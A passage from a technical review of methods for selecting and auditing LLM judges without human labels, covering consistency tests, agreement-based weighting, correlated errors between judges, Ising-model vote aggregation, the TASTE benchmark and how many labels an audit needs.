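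The age of the models is now a more serious limit. The candidates were already old when the paper was published, on March 14, 2026 according to the journal record. The only newer model is DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025, which the researchers used as a single judge but didn't put through the exam. It was less accurate than GPT-4 in pairwise judging on all three tasks (71.2%, 71.6% and 77.4%). People agree only modestly on the labels, so a more capable model may have little room to show its advantage.

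No published study appears to have repeated the Auto-PRE experiment or run all three tests on judges from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies that test some of the same traits.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured accuracy and position bias in 21 judges released between 2024 and 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences, accuracy ranged only from 78.8% to 85.1%. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, it ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Screening judges can therefore improve accuracy only a little on ordinary chat, but could improve it a lot on difficult factual material.

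Their results also give some support to the consistency test on current models. They measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Across the 21 judges, low bias on MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of about 0.61 with Cohen's kappa on JudgeBench, which is useful because the two benchmarks contain different items. But this measure differs from Pc, since a judge whose verdicts flip equally often in each direction has no bias by this definition.

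The preprint's pass mark for consistency, a Pc of 0.55, would now reject very few judges. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which corresponds to a Pc of 0.91 and 0.83. GPT-4o-mini changed 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench and was right on only 67.6% of the items, but it would still pass, with a Pc of 0.62. The researchers did not test confidence or pertinence.

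General reputation can't fully replace testing among these newer models either. With the models' built-in reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 was right on 81.2% of JudgeBench items, while the cheaper MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K2.5 were right on more than 86%. Rankings also varied between benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B coming 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

Judges can fail to change their verdict when a claim's meaning changes, and all three of Auto-PRE's tests could miss this fault. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim broader or more certain, for example by removing a "may", and human annotators confirmed that these should change the verdict.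 With thresholds that kept at least 90% of verdicts stable under the style edits, the judges kept 94.5% of the verdicts they should have kept but changed only 31.9% of those they should have changed.

A judge can have a high Pc and still miss a small overstatement, such as a dropped "may", because the order-swap test never changes which answer is right. The pertinence test checks whether a judge responds to a real difference, but an answer to another question is a much larger difference than one missing word. To check for small overstatements, an evaluator would need test pairs that differ in just that way.

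*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* applies a different set of checks to five judges from 2026, using answers from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. These checks include an audit of the raw scores for missing, duplicated or impossible values, which Auto-PRE lacks. Qwen3.8-27B, the local judge that was selected, had the highest rate of scores outside the permitted scale, at 8.0%. The researchers haven't yet had experts grade the answers, so the study can't show whether its screening picked an accurate judge.

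## Choosing judges by their agreement with other judges

Auto-PRE gives each candidate judge an exam. The main alternative that also needs no human labels is to have several judges assess the same answers, then infer how good each judge is from how well its verdicts agree with the others'. If competent judges respond to real differences in quality, they should mostly agree, while a judge that guesses won't consistently agree with any other judge. The inference fails when judges agree for another reason, such as a shared bias.

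### Ranking the models and the judges together

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate how good the answering models are and how much weight each judge deserves, both at once. Every answering model *i* has a quality score, *s*ᵢ. Every judge *k* has a discrimination, γₖ, a positive number that shows how strongly its verdicts follow the difference between two scores. The probability that judge *k* prefers model *i*'s answer to model *j*'s is the logistic function of γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ):

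P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

Suppose one model's score is 0.5 higher than another's. A judge with a γ of 2 prefers the better model's answer with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, while for a judge with a γ of 0.2 the probability is 0.52, close to chance. If every judge had a γ of 1, this would be the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games.

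The evaluator knows only which answer each judge preferred. A program starts from a guess and adjusts the scores and γ values until the observed verdicts are as probable as possible. Each verdict moves the scores by an amount proportional to the judge's γ and to how surprising the verdict was. In the example, if both judges prefer the weaker model's answer, the verdict of the judge with a γ of 2 moves the scores about 14 times as far. A judge's γ rises when the judge prefers the higher-scoring model's answer more often than current estimates predict.

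A judge that always picks the first answer gets a γ near 0 if the evaluator randomises the order, because each model then wins half of its comparisons whatever its quality. The method therefore penalises position bias without a separate swap test.

### Results against human rankings

The most informative result comes from Chatbot Arena, where ten judges compared the answers of 20 chatbots. The ranking by Xu and colleagues had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 20 models would also give a correlation of 0.9955. Equal weights already gave a good ranking, so there was little room for improvement.

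The weighted ranking also put GPT-4 first, while the unweighted one put it third, behind two versions of Claude. GPT-4's first place matches the general opinion of the time, but its weighted score was only 0.728, against 0.725 for Claude-v1, and both scores had confidence intervals more than 0.4 wide. On MT-Bench, the two methods ranked the five models in the same order.

Weights should matter most when good and bad judges are mixed. Xu and colleagues tested this with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, and weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference was the weighted method's own result on the full data, which favours that method. The experiment shows that a few good judges can reproduce a larger panel's ranking, but it does not show that the ranking is right.

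They also report that weighting makes the estimates more precise, citing narrower confidence intervals. On Chatbot Arena, the average interval shrank by about 5%, from 0.278 to 0.264. But comparing the widths directly is misleading because the two methods put the scores on different scales. The weighted scores covered a range about 32% smaller, so their intervals were wider relative to the differences between models.

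The simulations give a better reason to allow for unequal judges. When Xu and colleagues simulated verdicts from judges of varying quality, the equal-weight model's 95% intervals missed the true scores more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals kept narrowing around slightly wrong estimates. The weighted model's intervals still contained the true scores close to 95% of the time, though the simulated judges followed exactly the formula that this model assumes.

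### What γ does and doesn't measure

Xu and colleagues warn that γ should be read as how strongly a judge discriminates relative to the ranking the method learned, "not as a measure of objective correctness". If every judge consistently preferred worse answers, the method would reverse the ranking and still give every judge a high γ. A single good judge added to that panel would get a γ near 0 because it disagreed with the others.

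A judge can also get a high γ by recognising which model wrote an answer. Weaker models sometimes give the better answer. Suppose this happens in 35% of comparisons between two models whose scores differ by 0.5. A perfect judge would choose the stronger model 65% of the time, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.2. A judge that chose the stronger model 90% of the time because of its house style would have a γ of about 4.4. The method would give the second judge more than three times the weight of the first, although the second makes more mistakes.

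A judge's γ also depends on the other judges in the panel. The method sets the geometric mean of the γ values to 1, so one very poor judge raises everyone else's γ. In the mixed panel, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had a γ of 0.046 and Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest, 3.5. If the DeepSeek model were removed and the ranking stayed the same, Kimi's γ would be about 2.3. An evaluator can therefore use γ to compare judges within a panel, but not as a fixed pass mark across panels.

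Even the ranking of two judges can depend on the material. Llama 4 Scout's γ was about a third higher than Qwen2.5-7B's in the mixed panel, but only a twentieth of Qwen2.5-7B's on MT-Bench. Scout may be unusual, since Xu and colleagues found that most judges' values were similar on MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Its results are still a reason to estimate γ again for each dataset.

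The method needs enough data for each judge. When the total number of comparisons was small, adding judges sometimes made the ranking worse, because it left fewer verdicts for estimating each judge's γ. But the comparisons don't have to cover every pair of models. With 45 models and a fixed number of comparisons, using 9% of the possible pairs gave a ranking that correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs.

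### Do models that answer well also judge well?

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCO*, use the answering models as judges of one another. They assume that models whose answers other models rate highly are also better judges, as a respected scholar might be a better referee. In the preprint, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to 15 models as follows:

1. Every model answers a set of unlabelled questions.
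2. Five models, drawn at random, compare each pair of answers without knowing who wrote them.
3. Each judge has a weight, and a model's score is the total weight of the judges that preferred its answers.
4. A program adjusts the weights until they correlate as closely as possible with the scores.
5. The model with the lowest score stops judging, and the program repeats step 4 until 60% of the models have been dropped.

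Fifteen models make 105 pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs each method put in the opposite order to the human ranking.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all judges | 22 | 23 | 20 |
| PRE, with its human-marked exam | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| PiCO, without labels | 12 | 14.5 | 17 |

PiCO did slightly better than PRE on all three datasets, although PRE had human labels. The gap is only two or three pairs. The task is also to rank models, which is easier than judging single comparisons correctly because many errors cancel out.

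The experiment gives less support to PiCO's assumption that models that answer well also judge well. To test it, Ning and colleagues weighted the judges by their place in the human ranking, with weights evenly spaced from 1 for the best model to 0 for the worst. On Chatbot Arena, this left 23 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 24 when all the judges had equal weight. PiCO's optimised weights left 18, and the full method, which also drops judges, left 12. If good answering were a reliable sign of good judging, weights based on the human ranking should have helped more. These weights may differ too little between judges to show the full benefit, but most of PiCO's gain must come from something else.

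Other data suggest that the assumption is true on average, with large exceptions such as FastChat-t5-3b, the low-ranked chatbot that judged well in Chu and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough check on newer models, since 15 of their judges are also among the 45 answering models. For those 15, answer quality correlates with γ at about 0.6 on UltraFeedback and 0.5 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked about 30th for its answers but had one of the highest γ values on UltraFeedback (2.22), while GLM-4.5-Air ranked 22nd and had one of the lowest (0.12). However, γ measures how well a judge fits with the other judges, not how accurate it is.

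The wrong weights can also satisfy PiCO's objective. For example, six models might form two families of three, with each model preferring its own family's answers. If the program gives all the weight to the first family, that family gets the highest scores, so weights and scores match perfectly. They match just as well if it gives all the weight to the second family. The verdicts don't show which family is better, and the outcome depends on where the program starts.

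### When judges make the same mistakes

Correlated errors are the main weakness of every method that relies on agreement. In an invented example, four judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 70 of them. Judges A, B and C always choose the longer answer. Judge D ignores length and is right 90% of the time, whether the longer or the shorter answer is better.

| Judge | Right when longer is better (70 pairs) | Right when shorter is better (30 pairs) | Accuracy | Average agreement with the other judges |
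|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 70 | 0 | 70% | 89% |
| D | 63 | 27 | 90% | 66% |
| Majority | 70 | 0 | 70% | – |

The three biased judges outvote D every time, so the panel is no more accurate than any one of the three. Three judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached 78% by majority vote. An evaluator who dropped the judge with the lowest agreement would remove the best one. More data wouldn't help, because the percentages would stay the same with 10,000 pairs.

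To measure how far two models' mistakes overlap, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare their agreement with what chance would produce. For verdicts that are simply right or wrong, their measure reduces to:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. The full version of this measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

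This calculation requires knowing how accurate the judges are. Agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy because, without labels, two judges' verdicts aren't enough to tell whether 94% agreement comes from two 90% accurate judges with overlapping mistakes or from two independent judges that are each right 97% of the time.

Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that resemble them. Nine judges decided whether 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions were correct, without seeing the solutions. The more closely a model's mistakes matched the judge's on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the higher the judge rated its answers, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since good judges resemble good models, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71%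 of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions.

In a method like PiCO, a model can therefore get high ratings, and so more weight, partly by resembling the other models. The problem may also be growing, since Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their models date from 2024 and earlier, but the errors of Kohli's newer judges also overlapped substantially.

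### Modelling the dependence between judges

Classical methods for combining votes without labels assume that judges err independently. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the correct labels from the votes, then uses those labels to estimate each judge's error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If three judges share a bias, the method counts their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence and gives those judges more weight.

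*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* keeps the two alternating steps but adds a term for every pair of judges. An Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets whose neighbours tend to line up. Here each judge's vote, *J*, is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the probability of a pattern of votes, given the correct label, is:

P(votes | label) ∝ exp(sum over judges of *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + sum over pairs of *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ)

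*h*ⱼ measures how readily judge *j* votes "yes", and it depends on the correct label. *W*ⱼₖ is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote "yes" together and negative if they tend not to. In the simpler version of the model, *W* is the same for both labels, and the best decision is still a weighted vote, with weights corrected for the overlap between judges. In the fuller version, *W* differs between labels, so which judges agree is also evidence about the correct label.

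The paper gives an example with three judges, two of which usually vote alike. On one item, the first judge votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". A method that assumes the judges are independent puts the probability that the label is "yes" at 97%, even when it uses each judge's correct error rates. The true probability is 4%, because the second and third judges almost never vote "yes" together when the label is "yes". This combination of votes is therefore 25 times as likely when the label is "no".

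The example is extreme because that pattern occurs less than 1% of the time under either label, and two of the judges are wrong more often than right. Across all eight possible patterns, the correct model would be right about 86% of the time and the one that assumes independence about 84%. Ignoring dependence can therefore produce confident errors on some items while lowering overall accuracy only slightly.

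The researchers found larger gains with real judges. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The researchers used labels only to measure the results.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted votes, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
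| Ising model, same *W* for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different *W* for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Weighting the judges individually added only 1 to 3 points to the result from equal votes, while modelling the pairs added another 7 or 8. This suggests that overlap between judges matters more than differences in their accuracy. However, modelling the pairs requires estimating many more values. With six judges, the fullest version has 43, compared with 13 when the judges are assumed to be independent. The researchers fitted this version to between 1,000 and 3,000 items.

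Even this method needs the judges to disagree sometimes. If all six accept the same false claim, their votes look the same as when they all accept a true one. Xu and colleagues' ranking model doesn't address dependence, because it assumes that judges' errors are independent given their γ values and the models' scores.

### A worked screening: the dental hygiene coach

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* uses agreement more simply, to decide which judges to keep. The researchers had trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students and wanted a judge that could run on their own computers. Three local candidates and two commercial ("hosted") models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, used seven metrics to score 1,200 responses that no expert had labelled.

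The researchers used the agreement between the two hosted judges as a baseline, without treating either judge's scores as correct. They tested whether each local judge agreed with the hosted judges about as well as the hosted judges agreed with each other. A local judge passed on a metric if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in correlation included zero or lay above it, and the researchers kept the judges that passed on at least four metrics. The table shows the Spearman correlations for 400 responses, less a few that some judges failed to score. "Below" marks a metric on which a judge failed.

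| Metric | Between the hosted judges | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Granite-4.2-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.50, below | 0.46, below |
| Completeness | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Faithfulness to the scenario | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.29, below |
| Relevance | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.07, below |
| Following instructions | 0.50 | 0.11, below | 0.51 | 0.05, below |
| Safety | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.12, below |
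| Invented claims | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14, below |

Qwen and Gemma passed on six metrics each, and Granite on one. The researchers set the cutoff of four metrics after seeing the results, but any cutoff from two to six would have kept the same two judges. They then chose Qwen, mainly because its scores were closer to those of both hosted judges and it agreed with them more on correctness and completeness.

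The baseline is low. On safety, the hosted judges' correlation was only 0.34, so a local judge could pass while agreeing with them very little. A judge can also pass more easily with less data, because a small sample gives a wide interval that is more likely to include zero. On relevance, Gemma's correlation was 0.16 below the baseline, and it passed only because the interval, from −0.36 to +0.01, included zero. An evaluator could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a shortfall is acceptable and requiring the whole interval to stay within that limit.

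Low correlation with other judges doesn't always mean poor judgment. Granite gave 99% of responses the top score for relevance, which leaves almost no variation to correlate with other judges' scores. If nearly all the responses were relevant, a judge could score them accurately and still fail a test based on correlation.

Another check suggests that Granite was too lenient. One of the two coaching models produced 35 responses that ran to the length limit, most of them filled with repeated, unrelated or invented text. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the judges scored these responses between 0.37 and 0.55 lower on relevance than the same model's other responses. Granite scored them only 0.01 lower. This works like an accidental pertinence test, since the faults are obvious to a reader and the result doesn't depend on other judges' scores. It also revealed a fault in GPT-6.1 Sol, a hosted judge,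 which rated the faulty responses slightly more complete than the others.

The researchers also checked for self-preference, because two of the local judges came from the same families as the coaching models. They compared each of these judges' scores for the two models with scores from Gemma, which belongs to neither family. Neither judge detectably favoured the model from its own family.

The flags for invented claims show the problem of the lone dissenter in practice. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 responses, including 39 that no other judge flagged. The other four judges each had between 2 and 15 such lone flags. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been oversensitive, or it may, as judge D did in the example above, have caught inventions that the others missed. The researchers left this question to the expert review they plan as the last stage.

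### Combining agreement with the three tests

Measuring agreement between judges detects different faults from the ones Auto-PRE's tests detect. The table assumes that judges compare answers in pairs, that the order of the answers is randomised, and that the irrelevant test answers are longer than the relevant ones.

| Fault | Auto-PRE's three tests | Agreement with other judges |
|---|---|---|
| One judge guesses or always picks the first answer | Detected by the swap test | Detected |
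| One judge favours long answers | Detected by the pertinence test | Usually detected |
| Most judges favour long answers | Detected by the pertinence test | Missed, and good judges look bad |
| One judge accepts a false claim that others reject | Missed | Detected on the items concerned |
| All the judges accept the same false claim | Missed | Missed |

The fourth row is the main reason to add agreement to the exam, because a panel whose judges know different things will disagree about a false claim. Agreement also uses the judges' verdicts on the real material, so it doesn't depend on whether artificial test pairs resemble that material. But it requires at least three judges, most of them reasonably good.

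If an evaluator calculates weights from agreement before running the pertinence test, a bias that most of the judges share will increase their weights. Running the pertinence test first can remove those judges before they outvote the others. The evaluator can then look for pairs of judges that agree with each other much more than with the rest of the panel, and give each pair a single vote.

Frequent disagreement with the panel isn't enough reason to drop a judge that passes the exam. Reading 20 or 30 of the disputed items will often show whether the judge is making mistakes or detecting something the others miss.

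## Checking the chosen judges against a few human labels

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and its verdicts match the human labels on 80. If every label were reversed, the same verdicts would match only 20. The judge's order-swap consistency, its confidence and its agreement with other judges would stay the same, because none of them depends on the labels. A score based only on a judge's outputs is therefore evidence of accuracy only if we assume some link between the judge's behaviour and correct verdicts.

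### What the three tests assume

Each of Auto-PRE's tests needs its own assumption:

- The consistency test assumes that a judge whose verdicts survive a swap is responding to quality and not to another fixed feature, such as length.
- The confidence test assumes that a judge that is surer on easy comparisons also tends to get comparisons right.
- The pertinence test assumes that a judge that rejects irrelevant answers can also choose well between relevant ones.

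The argument about reversed labels only partly applies to the pertinence test, because the evaluator knows which answer in each pair is relevant. But the test only covers pairs in which one answer is irrelevant. Most real comparisons are between two answers to the same question, and a Pp of 0.95 doesn't show how often the judge gets those right.

The evidence for these assumptions comes from studies with human labels, mostly on news summaries, general questions and chat. The assumptions may not hold for other material.

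### TASTE: strong models that judge poorly

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark keeps only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Capping how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time.

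The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 41%. Even 60% could be luck, because if 19 judges guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60%. Their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, close to the actual 5.1. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, is better evidence that it has some ability.

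Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5, the most recent of the 19, scored 51%, while the oldest, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 56%.

Some of the inaccurate judges were quite consistent. Each model gave a probability that the first proposal was better, and Baig and colleagues measured how much that probability changed when they swapped the proposals or ran the same prompt again. The table shows six of the models.

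| Judge | Accuracy | Average change after a swap | Average change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56% | 20 points | 14 points |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 7 points | 5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 12 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 24 points | 19 points |

Opus 5's judgments changed less after a swap than Kimi K3's, but they were no more accurate than chance. Across all 19 models, those whose judgments changed more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46. This matches the evidence from other tasks, but the correlation is much too weak to choose a judge by. Here the consistency test could have ranked the candidates slightly better than chance, but it would not have shown that nearly all of them were guessing.

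It is less clear whether the confidence test would have revealed the problem. Baig and colleagues analysed accuracy, order effects and several biases, but not whether the models were more confident when they were right. They did split the pairs by whether other researchers agreed with the label, a rough measure of difficulty. Fable 5 was right on 64% of the 63 pairs where they agreed and 56% of the 16 where they didn't. Kimi K3 scored 57% and 56%, so pairs that were clearer to people were hardly easier for it.

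The pertinence test might even have favoured the wrong trait, because a judge gets a high Pp by paying attention to the question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to judge each proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question that prompted it, but the models still gave the question too much weight. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%, and Fable 5 scored 31%. When Baig and colleagues hid the question from five of the models, their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points on average. Agreement between the models would not have exposed this mistake either, because most of them made it.

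### Running a labelled audit

A small labelled audit could have detected this failure. It differs from PRE's human-marked exam in that people check a judge or panel that the evaluator has already chosen:

1. Fix the judge, the prompt and the accuracy it must reach.
2. Draw a random sample of the material the judge will assess.
3. Have at least two people label each item independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
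4. Run the judge on the same items, in both orders if it compares pairs.
5. Calculate the agreement and its confidence interval, and compare the interval with the required accuracy.

Labelling blind matters because people who see a plausible verdict may approve it without judging the answer themselves. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this the rubber-stamp effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They also warn against validating a judge on old systems' output, since a judge that could recognise the best answers a few years ago may not recognise the best ones now. The sample should therefore come from the systems being evaluated.

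Labeling mostly items where the judges disagree or have low confidence helps find faults, but it distorts the accuracy estimate. Suppose the judges disagree on 20% of items, and the chosen judge is right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%, but an audit made up half of disputed items would give 75%. To find faults and still estimate accuracy correctly, an evaluator can sample disputed and undisputed items separately and weight each group's result by its share of all items.

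If the evaluator uses the audit to choose among several candidate judges, the winner's score will be too high on average, since it is probably due partly to luck. The evaluator then needs fresh labels to estimate the winner's accuracy.

### How many labels

For a judge that agrees with a share *p* of *n* labels, the 95% Wilson interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

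If the judge is right on 40 of 50 items, *p* is 0.8. The centre of the interval is (0.8 + 0.038) ÷ 1.077 = 0.78, and the distance to each end is 1.96 × √(0.0032 + 0.0004) ÷ 1.077 = 0.11. If it is right on 160 of 200, the centre is 0.79 and the distance is 0.055. The table shows what an evaluator could conclude if the judge must be right at least 70% of the time.

| Result | 95% interval | Conclusion |
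|---|---|---|
| 27 of 50 (54%) | 40% to 67% | Reject |
| 40 of 50 (80%) | 67% to 89% | Undecided |
| 160 of 200 (80%) | 74% to 85% | Accept |

Fifty labels are enough to reject a judge that is close to guessing, and 200 can confirm that a good one meets a moderate requirement. An evaluator can start with 50 and stop if the judge is clearly failing, but should decide on this plan in advance. Checking after every few labels and stopping at the first favourable result would make a false pass more likely. Two hundred labels usually aren't enough to distinguish two judges whose accuracy differs by 5 points. That takes about 550 labelled items that both judges have assessed.

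Labeling time depends on what people compare. Baig and colleagues scheduled about 30 minutes per researcher for the three proposals on one question, including discussion. That comes to about 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable pairs. Comparing two short replies takes far less time.

### Choosing which items to label

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, found a way to get a better estimate from the same number of labels. Their method is for judges that give scores, and it estimates how well those scores correlate with human ones:

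1. The judge and several other models score every item. This is cheap because it needs no people.
2. The evaluator calculates the correlation between the judge's scores and each other model's scores, and averages these correlations.
3. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size the labelling budget allows, and repeats the calculation for each.
4. The program keeps the subset whose average is closest to the average for all the items.
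5. People label that subset, and the evaluator calculates the judge's correlation with their scores.

A random subset can by chance contain too many items on which the judge does well or badly. Step 4 discards clearly unrepresentative subsets, using the other models in place of human annotators.

Unell and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets of stories, summaries and medical text, with judges including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, its estimates had 18.7% less error than those from random selection. If a random subset typically missed the true correlation by 0.10, a matched one would miss it by about 0.08. The method reached the same precision with 32.5% fewer labels, which would save up to $1,041.67 of experts' time on one medical dataset.

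Matched subsets help less with the decision an evaluator usually has to make, which is whether the judge is good enough to use. They beat random subsets in 65% of comparisons on that task, compared with 84% for estimating the correlation.

The method works only if subsets that represent the judge's agreement with other models also represent its agreement with people. This may not hold if all the models share a bias. Matching also makes the sample non-random, so ordinary confidence intervals such as Wilson's don't strictly apply. For an audit that must support a public claim about accuracy, a larger random sample is easier to defend.

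### Which measure of agreement to use

The natural measure for pairwise judging is accuracy averaged over both orders of the two answers. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of 502 two-choice questions, uses a stricter measure that counts a question as correct only if the model is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% on the averaged measure and 0% on the strict one, while a coin toss scores 50% and 25%. Reporting both measures shows how much of a judge's error comes from inconsistency.

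Accuracy can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but misses all 10 unacceptable answers. Its Cohen's kappa is 0, because chance alone would produce the same agreement. An evaluator should also count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

For scores, an audit should measure agreement as well as correlation. Han and colleagues did this in two steps when they tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers that three experts had each compared with a reference answer. First, a judge's scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 judges passed. Second, the researchers calculated each judge's kappa with the experts and compared it with the experts' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801:

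*z* = (judge's average kappa − experts' average kappa) ÷ standard deviation of the experts' kappas

A judge reached the top tier if *z* was above −1, meaning that it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Of the 36 judges with a high correlation, 27 reached this tier, and the other quarter fell short on agreement.

The number of judges in the top tier depends on the cutoff. It would have been 18 with a cutoff of −0.5 instead of −1, and 33 with −1.96. The standard deviation is also uncertain, because three experts form only three pairs. Four judges scored above 1, which Han and colleagues rightly treat with caution. A judge can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other by staying close to the majority view, which may mean that it is more reliable or that it oversimplifies difficult cases.

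Some evaluators check only whether a judge ranks whole systems in the same order as people. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which several automatic measures matched people's ranking of the systems perfectly, though their correlation with people on single items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. If a judge is often wrong about single answers, its correct ranking of today's systems is weak evidence that it will rank new ones correctly.

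### Learning when to trust each judge

With more labels, an evaluator can also learn which judge to trust on which items. *Who Judges the Judge?*, the 2025 study that found judges less reliable on longer answers, proposes a method called LLM Jury-on-Demand. It uses human-labelled examples to train a predictor for each judge, which estimates from features of the text whether that judge will agree with experts. For each new item, the method selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by that reliability. On summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, its scores correlated better with human scores than did the scores of single judges or fixed panels.

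This addresses a limitation of Auto-PRE, which gives each judge one weight for a whole dataset. But it can't replace a label-free screen, because methods of this kind need expert labels from the start, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* points out. The evaluator also needs separate labels for the audit, because a predictor can fit the quirks of the examples it learned from. A similar problem can arise even when no predictor is trained. When Baig and colleagues showed models the researchers' earlier ratings, the models often looked for techniques a particular researcher liked instead of weighing the proposals.

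### The objection that people disagree too

Human labels are inconsistent too, as Feng and colleagues found when they swapped the answers shown to graduate students. In an extreme case, the researchers labeling comparisons for *TASTE* agreed with one another on only 53% of them before discussion. That is close to chance, so an audit with those first-round labels would have been nearly useless.

However, better labelling removed much of the inconsistency. Among comparisons on which a researcher was strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Agreement reached 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points, though only 18 comparisons remained. Averaging two researchers' scores without discussion didn't help. In the recorded discussions, about a third of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work, which people can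 correct. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what matters, and no labelling procedure can settle those.

Filtering leaves only the clearer cases, so the 77% agreement among researchers doesn't describe the many comparisons that the filter removed. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave researchers too little time to form a considered opinion, about ten minutes per proposal, and gave the models too few resources. But poor labels alone can't explain the models' results, because other researchers working under the same time limits agreed with the labels far more often than the models did.

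Random mistakes in the labels reduce the differences between judges but don't reverse them. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the judges'. A judge that is right 90% of the time will match 82% of the labels (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and one that is right 70% of the time will match 66%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Two people who are each right 90% of the time would also agree 82% of the time, so agreement between people is a fair standard for a judge. Shared mistakes are more serious because they make an audit overstate the judge's accuracy, as happens when the labellers and the judge both favour polished answers.

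### When a screen without labels is enough

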